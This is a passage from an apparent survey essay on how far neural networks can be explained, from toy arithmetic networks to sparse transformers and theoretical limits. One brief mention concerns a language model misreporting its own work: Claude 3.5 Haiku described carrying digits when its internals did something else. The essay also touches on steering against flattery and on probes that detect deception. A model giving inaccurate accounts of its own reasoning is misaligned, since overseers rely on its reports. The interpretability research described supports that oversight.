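Still other networks used more complicated methods, some without circles. So a correct explanation of one network may be wrong about another that learned the same sums. But the methods may have more in common than they appear to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind the different versions, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the rotation account to the operations of other mathematical groups. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network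 that produces its answers as images.

According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks that multiply use a few clean waves, which become visible when the numbers are arranged by exponent. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 4 by 5, you can add their exponents, which also happen to be 4 and 5. The sum is 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3³ is 6 modulo 7. (Directly, 4 × 5 = 20, which is also 6 modulo 7.) Multiplication therefore becomes addition on a circle. Before the numbers were arranged this way, the networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which made multiplication look like an exception that relied on a different and less interpretable method.

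### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter measure of an explanation than the share of variation it accounts for. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input, and a better understanding should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

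Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one lower, so the largest usually dominates, and the rest of the network copies whichever number dominates.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that takes a network's weights and calculates a percentage. The other is a mathematical argument that the accuracy of any network of this design is at least the percentage the program gives. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program has to assume the worst. The researchers wrote 102 versions and used the amount of arithmetic as the length of the proof. These are some of the averages:

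| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two of the network's components, with careful error limits | 2²¹ (2 million) | 61.0% |
| The same approximations, with crude error limits | 2²² (4 million) | 0.0003% |

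The second strategy uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Roughly, if the network is right on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original four, so the program only has to consider combinations of three numbers. The third strategy also uses the finding that attention rises steadily with the size of a number. This lets it group all the sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst one every time. That saves more work, but the guaranteed accuracy falls to 70 per cent for networks that are almost always right.

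The guarantee also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Proofs that relied on the simple attention pattern gave better guarantees for networks that followed it more closely, without being any longer. In the clearest case, closeness to the pattern accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together.

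The link between understanding and shorter proofs is less well established. In the table, the strategies after the second all need about as much arithmetic as each other, so most of the evidence comes from two large drops in length. The people who wrote the proofs already knew how the networks worked, and they say the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new.

The last row of the table shows a deeper problem. The calculation behind attention multiplies four grids of weights together. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each grid with its main pattern, which leaves small errors. These errors stay small in the real network, but nobody had a short argument that they must. Without one, a proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors, which is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee becomes worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short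 explanation exists for why such errors don't build up.

If so, a person can know exactly what a network does and still be unable to prove much about it. A few thousand random tests would estimate the accuracy of these networks better than any of the short proofs, though without certainty. The researchers suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and instead estimating how the errors typically behave.

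### Wolfram's rule arrays

Largest-of-four and modular addition both have neat solutions, and training produced something close to them. Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that training doesn't normally produce an identifiable mechanism. He reached this view by experimenting with "rule arrays", which are much simpler than neural networks and easy to draw.

A rule array is a grid of black and white cells that a program fills in row by row. The colour of each cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly above it and the two on either side of that. In one experiment, every position in the grid used one of two rules:

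- Rule 4 makes the cell black only if the middle one of the three is black and the other two are white.
- Rule 146 makes it black if all three are black, or if only the left one is, or only the right one.

The choice of rule at each position acts as a weight. The top row has a single black cell, and the goal is a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps. To find one, Wolfram's program switched the rule at one random position at a time and kept the change unless it moved the lifetime further from 50.

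The search succeeded easily. He ran it with different random changes and got different arrays, a few of them simple. In most, black cells spread in an irregular pattern that happens to disappear after 50 steps, with nothing that looks like a counter or timer.

Yet there is a simple solution. With rule 4 everywhere, a lone black cell produces another directly below it at every step. Placing rule 146 in its path just after step 50 turns the next cell white, and the pattern ends. Wolfram points out that random mutation normally misses this solution, and a rough count suggests why. The solution needs the right rule in the black cell's column and the columns on either side for 50 rows, or about 150 positions, so only about one array in 2¹⁵⁰ works this way. Presumably, far more arrays produce a complicated pattern that happens to die out at the right step.

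Wolfram explains the result by computational irreducibility, the same idea he applies to his single-axiom proof. He argues that simple rules produce an enormous variety of complicated behaviour, and that training picks out whatever happens to fit the goal. He compares this to building a wall from stones that were lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. He concludes that requiring machine learning to be understandable would probably rule out most of its successes.

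### Do the arrays behave like networks?

The 50-step goal is unusually easy to meet by accident, because it concerns one number and one starting row, and any solution that ends on time meets it perfectly, however tangled it is. Nanda and colleagues' network had to add nearly 9,000 pairs that were not in its training data, and a tangled solution that fit only the training pairs would have failed on them. Wolfram's search also had nothing like weight decay, and the network never got past memorizing without it.

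The kind of search also matters, though Wolfram's results are mixed. He tried a search that tests every possible single change and makes the best one, which is closer to gradient descent. On a similar lifetime problem, starting from a uniform array, it found what he calls a very "mechanical" solution. On a harder task, reproducing a mathematical function, the same method got stuck, while random mutation succeeded after 50,000 attempts.

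Wolfram doesn't prove that any of his arrays is irreducible. His evidence that they have no mechanism is mostly that the pictures look random, which is a weak test. The weights Nanda and colleagues studied would look random to anyone who didn't think to test for waves, and even people who did test for them misread the multiplication networks.

But he also trained an ordinary neural network of about 100 weights with the standard methods, and found its internal values just as hard to interpret. When he built a readable array by hand from a logical formula, it was considerably larger than the ones found by mutation. FunSearch's clearer program was also longer. If a search has limited space, the readable solution may therefore not fit.

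### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, has looked for the point at which explanations of trained networks fail. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent longest on a family of networks that receive numbers one at a time and must give the position of the second-largest.

The smallest network ARC describes in detail has ten weights and receives two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller. ARC worked out by hand how to build a perfect version with two neurons. After both numbers have arrived, one neuron holds the second minus the first, the other holds the first minus the second, and a negative result becomes zero. If the numbers are 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, which shows that the first number is smaller. The trained network's weights have the same pattern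 of signs but don't balance exactly, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC calculated that error rate from the weights, and it closely matched the rate in tests.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network.

ARC could only partly explain the network for ten numbers, which has 16 neurons and 432 weights and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. It could say roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others of the five help to calculate the largest number when one particular number is left out. This is useful because leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. Most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to separate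 in this way.

ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. That network has 22 neurons, so its solution would not have fit in the trained network, which has 16. Nobody knows whether an equally readable solution would fit in 16 neurons, so this may not be another case, like Wolfram's, of training failing to find a readable solution.

### Why 432 weights can be harder than 226,000

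| Network | Weights | Task | How much people can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 10 | Second-largest of 2 | All of it |
| ARC | 32 | Second-largest of 3 | More or less all of it |
| ARC | 432 | Second-largest of 10 | About 5 of 16 neurons |
| Gross and colleagues | About 8,300 | Largest of 4 | The method, but short proofs guarantee only about 70% accuracy |
| Nanda and colleagues | About 226,000 | Addition modulo 113 | The method, and 433 of 512 neurons to a good approximation |

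The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand, partly because ARC has a higher standard for explanations. It counts an explanation as good only if someone can use it to estimate the network's accuracy from the weights at least as precisely as random testing would with the same amount of computing. ARC says that even matching random testing would be a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection, including the one with 432 weights.

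ARC uses a harder test for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. The test counts, in bits, the facts about the weights that an explanation has to check and that could easily have been otherwise. For the ten-weight network, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, four comparisons for 4, and two near-perfect coincidences for 22. ARC considers the network fully understood because the total of 40 is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training needed to produce the network. The explanation checks each region of possible inputs separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially in deeper networks. For those networks, a complete list of checks would be much longer than the list of weights.

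Nanda and colleagues didn't try to meet this standard, but their network is probably easier to explain in the ordinary sense than ARC's. Modular addition is very regular, and the 433 neurons fall into five groups, each working with one wave, so a person who understands one group nearly understands the others. ARC's network has to track ten numbers with 16 neurons, few of which seem to have a separate function. If that is why it is harder to explain, giving a network more capacity than it needs could make it easier to understand, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

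ARC argues that researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous networks and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Large language models can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so anyone who hopes to explain such a model completely should first be able to explain a network that does only this.

The blogger jamesrahenry came 133rd of 311 in the first phase of a contest to predict a network's output without running it, and reports that mathematics alone was not enough. Many of the more successful entrants haven't published their methods.

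ARC plans to have an algorithm find and use the structure in a network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential gain with an extremely rare output that occurs only when three independent conditions all hold. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate how often that happens. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply the results, using about 3 million samples. The structure in a real network would be far more complicated, and ARC is prepared to accept a "non-human understanding" of it. An algorithm might be able to calculate from the weights how often a network will fail, even if no person could follow the explanation.

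## Large language models: how much has been explained

ARC could explain only part of a network with 432 weights. Large language models have billions of weights and perform far harder tasks. In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 families of mathematical results from one model, and in November Alpöge and Claude produced their proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Even if mathematicians come to understand that proof, they will not know how Claude found it.

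*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. The survey, published the same month as the Riemann proof, reports that most results from attempts to explain models completely still come from small, controlled settings.

Addition is a good test of how wide the gap is, because people already know a compact method. Children learn to add column by column from the right, carrying a 1 when a column reaches ten. Researchers therefore know what to look for in a model, but three groups have looked for this method and none found it.

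### Three accounts of 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once and never carries a digit. One path estimates the sum from the rough size of the two numbers and gets about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and has in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to the numbers from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only one of them that ends in 5.

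When Anthropic asked Haiku how it had got the answer to an addition problem, its reply described carrying the 1. Haiku had used a different method, and its reply matched the way people explain addition in the text it learned from.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized open models and found a method closer to the rotation method in Nanda and colleagues' small network. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, the models combine their points into the point for the sum.

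On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, which is the position of 95. On this second circle, 94 and 96 are hard to distinguish from 95 because they are only 3.6° away. They are easy to distinguish on the first circle, but 85 and 95 share a position there, so it takes both circles to leave 95 as the only answer.

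Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that changing the helix changes the model's answer, so the model does use the helix. But they didn't isolate the exact calculation that turns two helices into one.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons in several open models, including Llama 3. They found many neurons that each follow a crude rule. One might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when a number leaves a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the scores of everything from 90 to 110 and another everything ending in 5, and 95 gets the highest score because it fits the most rules. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and report that it explains most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic.

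These three accounts are more compatible than they seem, and may describe much the same calculation at the level of neurons, features and geometry. The circle of 100 and the straight line give the rough size of the answer, and the circle of 10 gives its last digit, so they could be the geometric form of Anthropic's two paths. A neuron that responds to one part of a circle would, on its own, appear to follow a rule about ranges or remainders.

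Nobody has shown this for a single model, however. The groups studied different models, and Zhong and colleagues found that even two small networks can learn different methods for the same sums. Researchers also disagree about whether the rules add up to one algorithm. Examining a model's mistakes might help settle this. A model that adds by rotation should be about equally reliable on all sums of a similar size, while the mistakes of a model that uses a bag of rules should cluster where few rules apply.

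All three accounts concern short sums that a model answers in one step. A current model can add two 30-digit numbers by writing out the columns or running a program, and anyone can then follow the written method. Much of what models do well relies on written steps or programs like these. But the model's internal computation still has to produce each digit and determine that the problem calls for addition, and Haiku's description of carrying is a reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as a record of that computation.

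### How researchers find features

Studies like Anthropic's depend on finding meaningful quantities inside a model. Single neurons are often hard to interpret, because the same neuron may respond to quotation marks, French text and dates. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons because each concept is a direction (a particular mixture of neurons) and the directions overlap.

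Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way. Treat their activations as coordinates on a sheet of paper, and draw three arrows from the centre, 120° apart:

- quotation marks: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- dates: (−0.5, −0.87)

A French passage might produce twice the second arrow, or (−1, 1.73). The first neuron's −1 is not enough to identify the concept, since a date could also produce it. But if only one concept is usually present at a time, someone who knows the three arrows can identify it from the two numbers together.

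A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns directions, called features, from a model's activations. Researchers record the activations on a large amount of text and train the autoencoder to rebuild each list of activations from a few features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands or millions. A person or another language model then labels each feature based on the passages where it is most active. The rebuilt list never quite matches the original, and no feature accounts for the difference. Barez and colleagues list other problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

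To explain a calculation, researchers also need to know how the features affect one another. Transformers alternate attention with blocks of ordinary neurons. Anthropic trained a "cross-layer transcoder", which uses features to imitate the output of those blocks. The researchers could then graph which features raised or lowered which others for a single prompt. They checked parts of the graph by suppressing features in the real model and seeing whether its answer changed as expected. This is how they found the two paths for addition.

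The graphs leave a lot out. They include separate nodes for the transcoder's errors, which have no interpretation. They also take the attention pattern as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model looked there. Anthropic reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even the successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. In a smaller test model, a version that ran on the transcoder's features alone predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

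The one-quarter figure is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model much weaker than the one that worked on the Riemann Hypothesis. It also depends on which prompts the researchers chose and which explanations they found satisfying.

A graph can also look complete and be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which produced the right outputs but misrepresented how the model computed them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary neurons gave an equally sparse description, and they question whether researchers need learned features at all.

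Even a perfect list of active features might not be enough to predict what a model will do. The philosopher David Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that people also need to know whether the system treats a statement as a belief, a goal or a supposition. He proposes a "thought log" that would record the system's beliefs, goals and suppositions over time, and calls it a long-term project.

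### Training a model with very few connections

Researchers can train a model to be easier to understand from the start. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each weight matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one in a thousand weights were nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated calculations.

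The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still give the right continuation a probability of roughly 86 per cent. They froze everything else at its average activation, so that it carried no information about the input.

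On average, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Dense models are ordinary models, which use nearly all their weights. Removing only the circuit for a task badly damaged the model's performance on that task, so the model did depend on that circuit.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and can be explained completely. One neuron detects that a string has opened. A second neuron is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

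Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This method should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100. The full model did make this mistake. Surprisingly, so did dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar method.

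That prediction is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size, because the researchers derived it from the mechanism and it covered inputs they had not used to find that mechanism. But they picked the three circuits they studied closely because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

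The circuits are also more connected to the rest of the model than they appear in the diagrams. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, and the task uses nine of them. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and supporting parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They thought that circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing which task to look for.

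### Reading the weights one at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python test meant to pick out those places. For one weight, the test checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

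To check a test, the researchers switched the weight on only where it mattered according to the test. If the test was right, the model should perform almost as well as before, and switching the weight on only in the other places should help very little. They then repeated the check on ten samples of new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable short description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
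| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. By this measure, sparse training made the weights about six times as likely to have a simple description. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the sparse models' predictions had a simple description.

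Most of the nonzero weights remained unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of all the weights in the sparse models can be explained, but that figure includes the zeros, which need no explanation. However, their tests could refer only to nearby words, so they would have missed a weight that depends on meaning or on something much earlier in the text. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Knowing that a weight matters at the word "import", for example, is not enough to explain how the model writes a program.

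### Circuits that give the right answer for the wrong reason

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated much of OpenAI's work on models trained on simple stories. He found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, although on one of three tasks the advantage was small and only some of the sparse models had it. But the circuits could misrepresent what the model was doing.

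Drori searched for a circuit that would perform a meaningless task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when" instead of "he" and "she". There was no reason to expect the model to contain such a circuit, but the search found one with about 30 components and more than 95 per cent accuracy. A circuit for the real pronouns needed about 10 components. The search can evidently assemble a circuit from parts that the model uses for other things.

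Another task used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In all the examples used to find the circuit, one name was male and the other female. A circuit can therefore succeed either by matching the pronoun to the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These methods give different answers if both names are male. The full model handled such sentences correctly 81 per cent of the time, so it can't have been relying on the second method. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well on the original examples. Many of these circuits almost always failed when the two names had the same gender.

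Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, name the two standards involved. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Drori's circuits had behavioural faithfulness on the examples used to find them but often lacked explanatory faithfulness, so they failed on new examples. Medical decision trees like those Flint criticized have the same weakness.

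Drori switched off the unused parts by setting them to zero. OpenAI set them to their averages instead, which Drori says may give more faithful circuits. The results are stronger evidence against the search for circuits than against sparse training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest available test, which requires the unused parts to be replaceable with any values they normally take. Their bracket circuit is better supported than most, since it predicted a mistake that the whole model then made.

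### What readability costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, calls this "a terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, and says he accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

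Sparse models are inefficient partly because of hardware. AI chips multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and zeros scattered through a block speed them up by almost nothing. The parts of an Nvidia H100 that could skip the zeros do only about a sixteenth as many operations per second as the parts that multiply whole blocks. Chips built for sparse models would help, but the researchers argue that even these would have to give up space to extra wiring.

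The effect of scale is mixed. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. When the researchers made the model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits got smaller and the predictions improved. A larger model has more places to put each connection, which reduces the need for one neuron to do several jobs. FunSearch's clearer program and Wolfram's hand-built array also needed extra room. But the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights.

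Less demanding kinds of readability require much smaller sacrifices. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) took finished models with up to 7 billion weights and trained them further to use fewer attention links between words. The models kept only about 0.4 per cent of the links and predicted text as well as before. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. But this simplifies only the routes that information takes, not the neurons that process it. In some image-recognition networks, pruning produced circuits with about 2.5 times fewer connections, but the individual neurons were no easier to interpret.

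The company Guide Labs makes the strongest claim that a model can be made readable without much sacrifice. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe its model Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. Just before the output, a layer represents the text in three parts: about 33,000 concepts with human labels, concepts that the model discovers for itself, and a remainder for anything the concepts miss. The score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of what these parts contribute, so a user can see which concepts raised a word's score and turn one of them up or down.

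Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the concepts and how much to the shorter training. To separate the two, the team trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing. They report that the layer lowers performance by a small amount that doesn't change with scale, and that the concepts became clearer as the models grew.

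The description of the penalty as fixed is doubtful. The fixed quantity is the difference between the exponents that describe how quickly the models' errors fall as computing increases. When the exponents differ, the ratio between the errors changes as computing increases. If they differed by 0.01, for example, the ratio would change by about 7 per cent with every thousandfold increase in computing. The penalty could still be worth accepting.

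A more important limit is that the concept layer explains only the last step. A user can learn that a concept such as "academic publishing" raised a word's score, but not how the billions of weights before that layer determined the concept's relevance. If Steerling solved a hard problem, most of the work would have happened in those earlier layers, which have no labels.

| Approach | Largest scale | What becomes easier to read | Reported cost |
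|---|---|---|---|
| Very few nonzero weights (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Whole circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times as much computing |
| Very few attention links (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*) | 7 billion weights | Which words influence which | Some extra training, with no loss in prediction |
| A layer of labelled concepts (Madsen and colleagues) | 8 billion weights | The step from concepts to the next word | Slightly worse scaling, according to the company |

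The three groups measured different things, so the table doesn't give a single measure of the trade-off in making a model readable. The size of the trade-off seems to depend on how much of the calculation a person is supposed to be able to read. The OpenAI result measures it most directly, and there readability trades off against computing more than against capability, because the sparse and dense models compared predicted code equally well. At that small scale, a more readable solution of the same quality existed, but ordinary training didn't find it. No one knows whether one exists for the abilities of a 2026 model at a practical size.

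Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model to help explain an ordinary dense model, not to replace it. "Bridges" translate the activations of each model into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. If this works at larger scales, people could learn about dense models by studying sparse ones, which are easier to read.

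### How far researchers expect to get

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can handle new inputs only if it has learned regularities in the world, and that a system with regularities can be described more briefly than by listing everything it does. The network therefore contains structure that researchers could look for. They also conjecture that people can understand this structure, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true.

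The first part of this argument is convincing. Nanda and colleagues' network did well on new sums only after it had learned a general method. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognize, a compressed computer file needn't be clearer than the original. Their argument supports the claim that compact accounts of networks exist, but it gives much less reason to think that people could follow them.

Other optimists expect rapid progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3. They hope the same small circuits recur in models of every size, as the bracket circuit seems to, so that researchers would know what to look for in the largest ones. Language models can also do much of the work, as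 they did when describing single weights. Researchers would then not have to spend a day on each circuit, though somebody would still have to make sense of millions of machine-written descriptions.

Some of the researchers who have lowered their aims did a lot to build the field. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, now works at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues gave up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. They proposed to start from a specific safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and use the simplest method that works. The team had already found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler tool that takes a weighted sum of activations, with the weights fitted to labelled examples.

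This is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on showing that full understanding is impossible. A probe that detects deception would be useful even if nobody could explain the rest of the model. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025), arguing that it may be impossible to compress such a large model into an explanation a person could understand. Gao and colleagues accept this possibility, writing that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

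Partial understanding of language models has had mixed practical results so far. Barez and colleagues describe steering, in which researchers compare a model's activations on contrasting examples, such as keeping to an honest answer and giving in to please the user. They then add the average difference to the model's activations while it runs. This can make a model less likely to flatter, but the effect often weakens on tasks slightly different from the examples. In many settings, telling the model what to do works better than methods that act on its internals.

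The two camps also want different things from an explanation. A developer who needs to catch a known kind of failure can test a probe against examples of it. Barez and colleagues recommend the ambitious approach to anyone who wants a guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour, because examples alone cannot establish this. But nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a language model, and Gross and colleagues had trouble getting a strong guarantee even for tiny networks they understood.

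## General arguments that capable systems must, or need not, be opaque

Nobody knows whether language models are impossible to explain or whether research on explaining them has barely started. Case studies can't easily settle this, since failing to find an explanation is weak evidence that none exists. Several people have therefore looked for arguments that would cover any sufficiently capable system. Most of these arguments concern complete understanding, meaning an explanation that matches the system on every input. People often need much less, such as an explanation that is right nearly all the time or that covers one dangerous behaviour, and this may be possible even if complete understanding is not.

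### Most functions have no small circuit

A Boolean function takes a fixed number of true/false inputs and gives one true/false answer. Two inputs have four combinations, and the function can give either answer to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. For *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible functions.

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that there are far too few small circuits to compute them all. He worked with relays, but the count is easier with logic gates, each of which combines two signals into one. A gate can do this in 16 ways, and each signal comes from one of the *n* inputs or one of the circuit's *s* gates. That gives at most 16(*n* + *s*)² possibilities for each gate, and at most (16(*n* + *s*)²)ˢ circuits. With ten inputs and 60 gates, there are fewer than 2⁹⁷⁶ circuits. But there are 2¹⁰²⁴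 functions of ten inputs, so fewer than one in 200 trillion has a circuit that small. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Inputs | Answers in the function's complete table | Almost every function needs more gates than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 30,000 |
| 30 | About 1.07 billion | 20 million |

Each extra input nearly doubles the number of gates needed, but some functions need far fewer. For example, deciding whether an odd number of 20 inputs are true takes only 19 gates.

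Useful tasks are probably not like random functions, because nobody can learn a random function from examples. Each output is independent of the others, so knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next. Nanda and colleagues' network could add pairs of numbers it had never seen, which would have been impossible if the answers had no pattern. Any task that a system performs well on unfamiliar inputs must have some structure.

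That structure could still be very large. A task with a thousand inputs might need a billion gates, which is far fewer than a random function of the same size would need but far too many for a person to follow. Shannon's count can't establish how many gates a particular task needs, because it proves that most functions need very large circuits without identifying one that does. For problems whose solutions are quick to check, the best lower bound anyone had proved by 2022 was about 3.1 gates per input.

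Shannon's argument concerns circuits that are right on every input, while Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, allows for mistakes. Rao's proof shows that, for a random function, almost certainly every description shorter than about 18 per cent of the complete table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. For a function of 20 binary variables, that limit is 189,000 bits. Rao puts the limit close to the table's full length, which is too high, because a program could store 60 per cent of the table, answer "false" everywhere else, and be wrong on only about a fifth of the inputs. So even a good approximation of a random function can't be short, but only because the function has no pattern to describe.

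### Predicting complex sequences

Shane Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) links capability to complexity more directly. It concerns programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each digit before they see it. A predictor succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg showed that a predictor needs about *n* bits of complexity to succeed on every sequence that a program of up to *n* bits can generate.

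The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Whenever the predictor predicts a 0, the next digit is a 1, and vice versa. A program can generate this sequence by running a copy of the predictor and reversing each answer. If the predictor is 10,000 bits long and the extra instructions take 200, the program is 10,200 bits long. A predictor that succeeds on all sequences of that complexity must therefore be longer than 10,000 bits. This also applies to programs that learn as they go, so no short learning procedure can be a universal predictor.

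Legg also proved that sufficiently complex predictors exist. But for any fixed set of mathematical axioms, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor is powerful enough.

The theorem covers every sequence up to a given complexity, including those built to defeat the predictor. Most real tasks are not built this way, and a simple predictor can succeed on a very complex sequence. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random bits and then contains only zeros, the rule "always predict 0" makes about half a million mistakes and then no more.

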